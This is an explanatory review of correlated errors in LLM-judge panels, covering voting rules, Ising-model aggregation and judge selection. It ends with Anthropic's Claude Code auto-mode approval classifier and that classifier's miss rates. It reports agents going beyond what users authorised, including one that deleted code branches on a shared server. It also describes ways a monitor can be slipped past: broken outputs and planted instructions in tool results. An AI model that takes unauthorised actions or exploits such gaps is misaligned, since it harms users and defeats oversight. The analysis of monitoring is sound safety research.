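The number of effective votes measures how redundant a panel's votes are and doesn't measure how often its majority is right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 RewardBench items. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together had only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of six strong models and five small ones had 3.83 effective votes, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time.

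### The shortfall against independent judges

Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error rates but voted independently, to see how much the correlation reduced accuracy. Kohli first measured how often each judge gave each label, given the correct label, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Then, 10,000 times for each item, the simulation drew each judge's vote at random from these frequencies and took the majority.

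| Dataset | Mean phi | Effective votes | Real panel | Simulated panel | Shortfall (points) | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 22.0 | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 14.0 | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 7.6 | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 | 95.5% |

Part of the 22-point shortfall on MNLI comes from its having three labels. Independent judges' wrong votes split between two labels, so the right one can win with less than half of the votes. The judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. With two possible answers, a majority of nine independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 87% of the time, compared with 94% with three labels. AlphaNLI and RewardBench have two answers, so their shortfalls of about 7 points are a better guide to yes/no checks, but the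 judges were also more accurate on them, which leaves less room for a shortfall.

Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they would have been if the judges had made errors independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other items.

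Some items are hard for everyone, which alone makes judges' errors coincide. To test how much of the correlation this explained, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average phi fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so human disagreement accounts for little of the correlation. Some items could still be hard for models for reasons that do not divide people, but the judges' errors would coincide whatever the cause.

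### Why more votes stop helping

A small example shows how a large panel can be barely better than one judge. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on 70% of the items and 20% of the time on the other 30%, which contain a trap, and that the judges err independently on any given item. A single judge is then right 69% of the time overall. Because the judges tend to err on the same trap items, the correlation between two judges' errors (phi) is 0.48, and nine judges have 1.9 effective votes.

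A majority of nine is right on nearly all of the easy items but on only 2% of the trap items, which gives 70.5% overall. As the panel grows, its accuracy falls towards 70%, because the majority becomes certain to get the trap items wrong. If each judge had a 69% chance of being right on every item, a majority of nine would be right 89% of the time.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) applies a model of this kind to juries in which one model votes several times. Each item has its own chance of a correct vote, and the spread of these chances is fitted to the observed correlation. Predictions that assumed independent votes were off by a median of 7.8 points on one dataset and 9.3 on another. Including the correlation reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

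### The best judge and the panel

On MNLI, Kohli's panel scored 0.2 points higher than its best member, Qwen3-32B, a difference well within chance. On the other three datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed little of that gap.

Removing one judge raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI for six of the nine judges. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that a smaller panel would do better on new items. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.1 to 2.6 points, and the largest of nine differences is probably inflated by luck, as with picking the best of many questions for Jev. Removing Gemini raised accuracy but slightly lowered the effective number of votes.

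Other studies mostly agree that a panel does about as well as its best member. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries on seven sets of graded items, and none was significantly better than the best judge on any set. In the same study, a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 82 of 83 items on which Jev was confidently wrong. *SynthAVE* (2026) is an exception. Its panel of 21 judge configurations for labelling products outperformed every individual judge, despite having only about 2.6 effective votes.

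### Different companies, similar mistakes

Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a phi of 0.60, GPT-4o and Claude 0.59, and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 0.56. The two OpenAI models had a phi of 0.44, as did the two Meta models. Pairs from different families averaged 0.39.

Two same-family pairs are too few to conclude that family doesn't matter. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But in Kohli's data, a panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average group of seven. Kohli's explanation is that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

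Kim, Garg and colleagues (ICML 2025) had found a similar pattern among over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mostly using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the HELM leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

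Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for developer and, where known, architecture and size. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

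Accurate models may agree more partly because most of the questions they miss have a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. This measure also can't be used for yes/no checks, where two wrong answers are always the same. The later work by Hossain and colleagues avoids that problem by using the correlation between models' errors on two-way choices. On the same RewardBench items, the average correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and 0.20 among five small open models.

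The correlation (phi) between a strong model and a small one was only 0.07. Given the two groups' average error rates, it could have reached about 0.5, so the overlap was small. This is why the mixed panel had so many effective votes. The panel was still less accurate than the three strongest models, because the small models were right only 66% of the time.

Having the judges reason before they answered made their errors more alike. On MNLI, mean phi rose from 0.391 to 0.456, the effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, but did not test this directly. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and sampling answers more randomly made almost no difference, and the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.17.

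### The comparison with people

Kohli estimated that human labels had 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the models. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from its pool of 100, treating the annotators as interchangeable rather than using a fixed panel. Ten particular people with similar backgrounds could share more mistakes than this estimate suggests. The comparison also slightly favours people because the same 100 labels determine the right answer.

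Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same datasets but measured how well a panel estimates the division of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one label and 40% another, a panel could match the majority but still estimate the 60/40 split poorly. They calculated that the votes of 32 models estimated the division as accurately as 2.3 random human labels per item on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. They projected that another 32 similar models would add the equivalent of at most about 0.1 human labels per item.

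### Three models with the same wrong answer

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to four ensembles of three models each, which answered by majority vote. Without reference material, all three models in an ensemble chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions on average. With retrieved reference text, they did so on 6.5%.

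The average model in the wider study was right 73.5% of the time without reference material. Three independent models with that accuracy would all be wrong on about 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong option even less often. The ensembles' final answers were wrong on 17% of questions, and about a third of those mistakes were unanimous.

The highest rate, 9.0% (18 of 200 questions), came from the ensemble of large models (Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1) with retrieved text. With counts this small, the differences between ensembles could easily be chance. On average, the ensembles were slightly less accurate than their best member and made slightly more errors that a radiologist had labelled high-risk.

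Any one of the three models would have given the same wrong answer alone, so voting did not create these unanimous mistakes, though Wind and colleagues call them a new failure mode that ensembles introduce. The mistakes are dangerous if a system accepts unanimous answers and sends only disagreements to a person, because it would never send these questions for review.

Better information helped much more than voting. When a clinician supplied a short explanation that supported the right answer, the average accuracy of the 34 models in the study rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. A real system could not count on such help, because the clinician already knew the answer, but the gain suggests how much the models' mistakes depended on missing information.

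### The case for a panel

Panels do better in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues. They proposed a "panel of LLM evaluators" made of three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel judged whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On three question sets, its kappa for agreement with human judges was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4, a much larger model. The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper.

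GPT-4's prompt accounts for some of the difference. Telling the model not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725. Kohli writes that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but they mainly compared it with GPT-4, and they also reported each member's results. The panel beat its best member on two of the three sets, by 0.014 and 0.004, and lost by 0.006 on the third. The same member was best on the first and third sets, and a different one was best on the second.

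The last point matters because a developer can identify the best judge only after labelling some items. Without labels, the fair comparison for a panel is the average judge, or whichever one the developer happens to pick. Li and colleagues' results with 32 models show what this changes:

| Dataset | Average judge | Majority of 32 | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66.0% | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 81.2% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
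| AlphaNLI | 90.6% | 93.0% | 93.5% |

The majority beat the average judge on all three datasets, by 2.4 to 5.3 points. A developer who chose one judge by its reputation or its score on another task could do much worse. Grok 4.6 was the most accurate of the 32 models on AlphaNLI and the least accurate on MNLI.

Finding the best judge can take many labels. If two judges disagree on 10% of items and one is 2 points more accurate, a developer needs about 1,000 labelled items to distinguish that gap from chance. A small panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad judge when labels are limited, but with enough labels, one good judge is usually about as accurate as the panel and costs less.

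A developer with labels can also use them to choose the members of a panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less with those of the other members. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

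### From language inference to policy checks

Kohli's models are no longer the best available, but newer models have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. These had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. The panel was more than three times the size of Kohli's but had about the same number of effective votes, or fewer.

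The labels are a more serious limitation. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and at least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On the most contested items, a judge's "error" may be a reasonable minority view. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement. However, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 clearer items, so contested labels explain at most a small part of the correlation.

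Deciding whether one sentence implies another is also a different task from detecting a policy violation. Two later studies used tasks closer to violation detection. Li and colleagues had a panel of 32 models label online comments as toxic or not and found 1.68 effective votes, though they again chose many contested items. Hossain and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences between responses that includes safety judgments. Ten judges, built from five small models with two prompts each, had 2.89 effective votes, and the three strong models had 1.37. All of these panels voted on a single question, so the numbers do not apply to a list of checks for different rules. Checks that share one prompt may also depend on each other in ways these experiments did not test.

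Majority accuracy is also a poor guide to the miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate. Kohli computed phi over all items at once, but a safety check needs separate figures for violations and harmless items. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured the overlap in misses directly. Three small models judged factual claims in which the researchers had changed a number or a name, and accepting a false claim counted as a miss. The average phi between the models' misses was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names.

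If one rejection is enough to flag a claim, the panel misses only the false claims that all three models accept. All three accepted a false claim 3.1 times as often as independence would predict for numbers, and 18.1 times as often for names. These ratios can differ this much at a similar phi because they also depend on how often each model misses. With two checks and a phi of 0.4, shared misses are 1.4 times the independent rate if each check misses half of all violations, but 4.6 times if each misses 10%. When the same three models also received a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim.

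Instead of using a majority vote, an operator could flag every item that at least two of the nine judges flag, or require at least eight. A panel that is no more accurate than its best judge under majority voting could still be better than that judge at one of these thresholds, which Kohli did not test. Shared errors also limit how much changing the threshold can help. If all nine judges wrongly flag the same 2% of harmless texts, the panel flags those texts at every threshold, and the operator cannot reach a false alarm rate of 1% without switching the panel off.

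## Voting rules other than the simple majority

A developer can replace the simple majority with a different threshold for flagging an item, or give the judges unequal weights. Which change helps depends on whether the judges make more false flags than missed violations, or the reverse, and on whether they err on the same items.

### Judges that accept almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied judges whose errors are strongly biased in one direction. They collected 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and had 14 language models write feedback on each. All 14 models then judged every piece of feedback valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that did not exist.

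Most judges wrongly flagged less than 4% of valid feedback as invalid, but they caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but it also wrongly flagged 16.2% of valid feedback.

The study aimed to estimate how good each of six feedback-writing models is, so for each model it compares the share of feedback that a method accepts with the share that the experts accepted. The method's "error" is the largest of these six gaps, not the share of items it judged wrongly.

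| Method | Largest gap (points) | Judges' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 | As returned |
| Majority | 14.8 | As returned |
| Majority | 4.8 | Repaired |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges | 2.8 | Repaired |
| Regression on human labels | 1.2 | Either |

AICET's summary of its own research, *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, compares a 14.8-point gap under the majority vote with a 2.8-point gap under the veto. But the first figure comes from raw outputs and the second from repaired ones. On repaired outputs, the veto lowered the gap from 4.8 to 2.8 points.

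GPT-4 had the lowest share of valid feedback, 86.5%, so a method that accepted everything would have a gap of at most 13.5 points. The two largest gaps, 14.8 and 17.6 points, are therefore possible only if a method rejects too much.

### How malformed outputs break a majority

About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing because some judges misquoted the feedback they were judging, used the wrong field name or invented a label such as "partially valid". The majority rule accepted an item only if at least eight judges called it valid, so every missing verdict counted as a vote to reject.

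The missing verdicts must have clustered on the same items, because repairing the outputs cut the largest gap by 10 points, and failures scattered at random would have had little effect. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and returns a usable verdict 90.3% of the time votes "valid" on 86.7% of them. Fourteen such judges, if independent, would fall short of eight votes on only about 0.1% of valid items. Feedback on a range of lines, such as "2-3", could plausibly cause several judges to fail at once.

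The repair matched near-identical text, line numbers and labels, and reduced the missing verdicts to 3.5%. It made little difference to the veto, which rejects an item only when four judges explicitly mark it invalid. A missing verdict therefore counts as acceptance, which is a good guess when 92.5% of items are valid. The same default is riskier in a safety monitor, where an attacker who can make several checks return broken output could get a violation through.

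### Four flags or seven

The binomial formula for a k-of-n vote shows why a low threshold suits these judges. The table assumes 14 independent judges, first with the study's typical rates and then with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Seven flags are enough to reject under the majority rule, because they leave at most seven votes for "valid", which is not a majority.

| Flags needed | Typical judges: invalid caught | Typical judges: valid flagged | Gemini's rates: invalid caught | Gemini's rates: valid flagged |
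|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 43.5% | 100.0% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 18.0% |
| 7 | 3.8% | under 0.01% | 70.3% | 0.3% |

Fourteen typical judges raise an average of 3.5 flags on an invalid item and 0.6 on a valid one. A majority vote misses nearly all invalid items because its threshold of seven flags is far above both averages. A threshold of four catches almost half of the invalid items and produces very few false alarms. With Gemini's rates, the averages rise to 7.5 and 2.3 flags, and a four-flag veto would wrongly reject 18% of valid items.

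The real panel gained less than the formula predicts. The veto caught 30.9% of invalid items, compared with 19.2% for the majority, and it flagged 4.5% of valid ones. All 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid items, so no threshold could have caught those. Independent judges would all miss only 1.8%.

A method that misses 69% of invalid items can still estimate quality well, because its misses and false alarms partly cancel. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, the veto accepts 0.955g + 0.691(1 − g) of it. This estimate equals g when g is 93.9%, which is close to the true figure for most of the six models. If 50% of the feedback were valid, the veto would accept 82%. Jain and colleagues also used the human labels to choose the threshold of four. On held-out models and unrepaired outputs, the veto's largest gap was 4.4 points.

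### Correcting the estimate by regression

The regression method models this bias directly. If a judge accepts a share v of valid items and catches a share c of invalid ones, it should accept

g·v + (1 − g)·(1 − c)

of a model's feedback. Suppose v is 0.96, c is 0.25 and the judge accepts 93% of the feedback. Solving for g gives (0.93 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75) = 86%. The estimate is fragile for one such judge, because a 1-point change in the share it accepts moves g by almost 5 points. The researchers therefore fitted g for all 14 models and both rates for all 14 judges together, and used the human labels to anchor the fit.

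Without any human labels, the largest gap was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback made the method about as good as the veto, and labels for five models reduced the gap to 1.2 points. Comparing that figure with the veto's 2.8 points somewhat favors the method, because fitting on five of the six models leaves only one for testing. The 1.2 is therefore an average of single gaps, while the 2.8 is the largest of six. Still, with labels for four or more models, the gap was smaller than the best voting rule's, whichever models were labeled.

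Regression estimates how much of a model's output is valid without identifying which items are valid. It can help a developer compare two models, but it doesn't work for a monitor that has to block individual items.

### Estimating weights without labels

A developer who knows each judge's error rates can calculate how much weight to give its vote. If the judges err independently, a flag from a judge with false alarm rate a and miss rate m multiplies the odds of a violation by (1 − m)/a, and a clearance multiplies them by m/(1 − a). For a judge that catches 25% of violations and flags 4% of harmless items, a flag multiplies the odds by 6.25 and a clearance by 0.78. With 14 such judges and a base rate of 7.5%, two flags leave the odds at 0.16 to 1 and three raise them to 1.3 to 1, so three is the lowest threshold at which a violation is more likely than not.

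In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating judges' error rates without labels. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's. It then measures each judge's error rates against these answers, uses the rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

This works if agreement is a sign of being right. When several judges make the same mistakes, their agreement shapes the provisional answers, so they look reliable when measured against those answers. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested a panel of 13 agents on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Six ran on the same Llama model and were right only 43% to 49% of the time, while four ran on Qwen models and were right 76% to 83% of the time. Dawid-Skene-type methods ranked the Llama group as the most reliable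 and did worse than a simple majority vote.

Berti-Equille's remedy gives each group of agents that share a base model, or that agree unusually often, about one vote in total. Compared with a simple majority, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on 160 questions and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000. But in tests on 2,852 smaller panels, this rule lowered accuracy when the largest group of similar agents was also the strongest. Berti-Equille found no label-free statistic that could distinguish cases where the rule helps from cases where it hurts.

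### Two judges that copy each other

An example shows the right correction. Suppose half of all texts violate the policy. Judges A and B are each right 80% of the time and always give the same verdict. Judge C is independent of them and right 90% of the time. Now suppose A and B flag a text and C clears it.

A rule that assumes independence multiplies the odds by 4 for each of the two flags and divides by 9 for C's clearance. This gives 16/9, or about 1.8 to 1 in favour of a violation, so the rule flags the text. But B's vote adds no information to A's, so the correct odds are 4/9 and the text is probably harmless. The independence rule always follows A and B, so it is right 80% of the time, while the best rule follows C and is right 90% of the time.

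Here it is enough to give A and B smaller weights, because they copy each other equally on violations and harmless texts. Now suppose they share false alarms but catch violations independently:

| Verdicts | Share of violations | Share of harmless texts | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both flag | 64% | 19% | 3.4 |
| Only A flags | 16% | 1% | 16 |
| Only B flags | 16% | 1% | 16 |
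| Neither flags | 4% | 79% | 0.05 |

One flag from A or B is now stronger evidence than two, because A and B almost never raise a false alarm separately. If C clears the text, a flag from A alone gives odds of a violation of 16/9, so the best decision is to flag. If B also flags, the odds fall to 3.4/9 and the best decision is to clear. A weighted vote with positive weights cannot reproduce this, because an extra flag always raises its score. The rule that assumes independence is right on 86.8% of texts, which is worse than C alone, while the best rule is right on 92.9%.

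### Interaction terms in the log-odds

Amazon researchers Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, build such corrections into the voting rule. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes atoms that tend to align with one another. In the version for judges, each judge has its own tendency to flag, and each pair has a coupling that makes joint flags more or less likely. With J equal to 1 for a flag and 0 for a clearance, the log-odds of a violation are

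b + Σ a_j·J_j + Σ b_jk·J_j·J_k,

where the last sum runs over all pairs. Each b_jk is the pair's coupling on violations minus its coupling on harmless texts. If the couplings are the same in both classes, every b_jk is zero and the best rule is an ordinary weighted vote, though with different weights from those that independence would give. If they differ, the pair terms remain.

In the example with shared false alarms, A and B contribute

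−2.98 + 5.76A + 5.76B − 7.31AB.

A single flag gives 2.8, and two flags give only 1.2. C then adds or subtracts ln 9, or 2.2.

In the paper's own three-judge example, the true probability of one label is 3.8%, but a rule that assumes independence puts it at 96.8%, even with the correct error rates for each judge. The example is extreme because two of the three judges vote for the wrong label most of the time.

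### A proof that more judges may not help

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the loss from assuming independence can persist no matter how many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance on both harmless texts and violations. Their proof uses judges whose votes depend weakly on one another for harmless texts and strongly for violations.

Suppose about 30% of the judges flag any given harmless text. On violations, the judges' votes are correlated. With probability 0.7, about 90% of them flag a given violation, and with probability 0.3, only about 10% do. Each judge then catches 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of violations and has a false alarm rate of 30%.

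A rule based only on these individual rates flags a text when the share of judges who flag it exceeds a cutoff somewhere between 30% and 66%. It clears every violation that only 10% of the judges flag. If half of the texts are violations, it is wrong on 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of texts, whether there are a hundred judges or a million. The best rule also uses the fact that about 30% of the judges flag a harmless text, so a share of 10% indicates a violation as clearly as 90% does. If the rule flags every text with a share below 20% or above 80%, the error rate approaches zero as the panel grows.

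The proof works by counting how many combinations of votes produce each share of flags and weighting them by the coupling. A single share dominates when the coupling is weak, and two dominate when it is strong. In the strong case, the probability of landing far from both shares falls exponentially with the number of judges.

Few real panels will give violations fewer flags than they give harmless texts. The theorem also concerns the best rule for a known model, and the researchers say they have not extended it to rules fitted to data.

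### The Ising model on real judges

The experiments used ten judges, including three Claude models, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, three Llama models and two from DeepSeek. They judged whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a news summary is correct. The researchers fitted all the rules without labels, except the plain majority, which needs no fitting. Accuracy on test items was:

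| Task | Majority | Weighted, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, couplings differ by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The Ising rules beat the weighted vote by 6 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from modelling the couplings between judges. Letting those couplings differ by class added about 1 point on two tasks and nothing on the third. On the summaries task, judges were nearly independent on bad summaries but strongly coupled on good ones. The more flexible model may have had too little data for this task, since ten judges form 45 pairs and it had to estimate 90 couplings across the two classes from at most 1,000 summaries.

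The paper's results call for caution because it doesn't report the accuracy of the best single judge, which matched or beat the majority on every dataset in Kohli's study. The researchers also tuned settings by hand "for best performance", which presumably required labels, so the method may do worse without them.

### Choosing judges by the information they add

Another approach is to change the panel instead of the voting rule. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one that tells them most about the right answer, given the answers they already have. They measure this as mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits. If errors are equally likely whichever answer is right, the gain from a new model has three parts:

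information about the answer − overlap in answers + overlap in errors.

An exact copy of a judge shows why shared errors are added to the score rather than subtracted. A judge that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits about an evenly balanced yes/no question. Its copy provides the same 0.28 bits, overlaps completely in its answers (1 bit) and shares all its errors (0.72 bits). The gain is 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0, so the copy is useless. Without the last term, the score would be −0.72, as if the copy did harm, and the method would favor models too strongly just for being different.

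The researchers tested this on medical exam questions converted to yes/no form. Selection without the error term picked GPT-4.1-nano, which had 66.8% accuracy, by the third step. With the full formula, a panel of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong about 16.9% of the time, so the panel chosen with the full formula improved on it by roughly half a percentage point.

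Larger panels did worse. On MMLU, the error rate was 14.1% with six models and about 17.1% with all thirteen. The method uses how often each combination of votes was right in the labelled data, and thirteen models can produce 8,192 combinations, more than the 8,000 labelled questions.

Turkmen and colleagues also calculate an error floor for an unlimited panel. In their model, each judge errs when a hidden score falls below a cutoff, and the score mixes a difficulty shared by all judges with noise of the judge's own. If each judge has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of the best possible rule approaches

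Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a ρ of 0.55, the average on the medical questions, the floor is 12.8%. With a ρ of 0.2 it is 3.0%. These correlations are between hidden scores and are higher than phi. A ρ of 0.55 corresponds to a phi of about 0.33 at this accuracy.

### Kohli's test of other rules

Kohli tried three alternatives to majority voting on the nine-judge panel. One, Dawid-Skene estimation, used no labels. The other two used labelled items, one to weight judges by their accuracy and the other to choose weights that minimise correlated error.

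| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

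Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between majority voting and the simulated independent judges. Correlation weighting closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI.

Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is stronger than the table supports. Giving all the weight to one judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it closes 46% of the gap, though a developer needs labels to find that judge. Accuracy weighting was also a weak test. If each judge's weight is its accuracy and the accuracies are similar, any five of nine judges outweigh the other four, so the result on a two-way question is the same as a simple majority. This would explain why the figures for AlphaNLI and RewardBench did not change.

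### Why the results differ

The error floor of Turkmen and colleagues differs from the Amazon proof, in which the best rule's error vanishes, because the two results rest on different assumptions about dependence. In the floor model, judges fail together in the same way on violations and harmless texts. A violation that most judges miss then produces the same votes as a harmless text that most judges clear correctly, and no rule can tell them apart. In the Amazon proof, dependence differs by class, so a rule can use the pattern of votes to identify the class.

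Kohli's result is compatible with both, because none of the three rules in that test can use a difference between classes in how strongly judges' votes depend on one another. An Ising rule might have done better, but nobody has run one on those votes. The studies also measured improvement differently. Kohli measured progress towards the performance of a panel of independent judges, which may be out of reach for any rule. The Amazon researchers measured improvement over the majority, which is easy to beat when judges err mostly in one direction, as in the Singapore study.

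The amount of labelled data matters at least as much. Berti-Equille found that with 20 labelled questions, picking the most accurate agent beat every way of combining answers on three of four benchmarks. Those agents differed greatly in accuracy, so 20 questions were enough to find a good one. Kohli's judges were all between 64% and 72% accurate on MNLI, so telling them apart would take far more labelled examples.

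A developer can also use labelled examples to choose the voting rule. Hossain and colleagues trained a selector to choose among a plain majority, a 75% majority and two rules that discount shared errors, using 100 labelled examples from each new dataset. On eight datasets of factual claims, it chose the plain majority every time. Its options did not include a low threshold like the Singapore veto. Such a threshold has only one number to fit, and a developer can test it on the same labelled examples.

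## Checks in series: the approval classifier in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a cascade of two checks, rather than a panel, to decide whether to allow a proposed action. The second check runs only on actions the first one flagged. Anthropic has published error rates for both.

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked the user to approve most of these actions. Users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and the company worried that people had stopped reading them. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server.

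In auto mode, a classifier approves or refuses actions in the user's place. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) and made it the default on several plans in August.

### Three tiers and one verdict

Most actions never reach the classifier, because auto mode lets two tiers of actions through without a check. The first tier covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, plus whatever the user has specifically allowed. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which a programmer can review later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

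The classifier is a language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. Its prompt contains more than twenty block rules in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things outside the trusted environment, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The model looks for a block rule that matches the action, then for a listed exception, then for evidence that the user authorised the action. It returns one verdict for the whole list, so the model combines the rules itself, without separate code. The developer therefore doesn't have to divide an overall false alarm limit among separate thresholds for each rule, but the single verdict doesn't show how well the model applies each one.

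The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, because they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, because they could contain planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on its test of real dangerous actions. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly requested.

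### Error rates of the two stages

In the first stage, the model answers with a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, under instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If it answers "no", the action runs. If it answers "yes", it gets the same prompt again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. OpenAI uses the same two-stage design, with small classifiers running ahead of Safety Reasoner.

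Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
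|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, as under any all-flag rule. Let a₁ and m₁ be the first stage's false alarm and miss rates, and let a₂ and m₂ be the second stage's rates on the actions it sees. Then

false alarm rate = a₁·a₂, and miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂.

For the second stage, a₂ = 0.4/8.5 = 4.7%, so it clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flagged. On the real overeager actions, m₂ = (17 − 6.6)/93.4 = 11%, so it also clears about one in nine of the actions that the first stage correctly flagged. On the synthetic leaks, it clears 4%.

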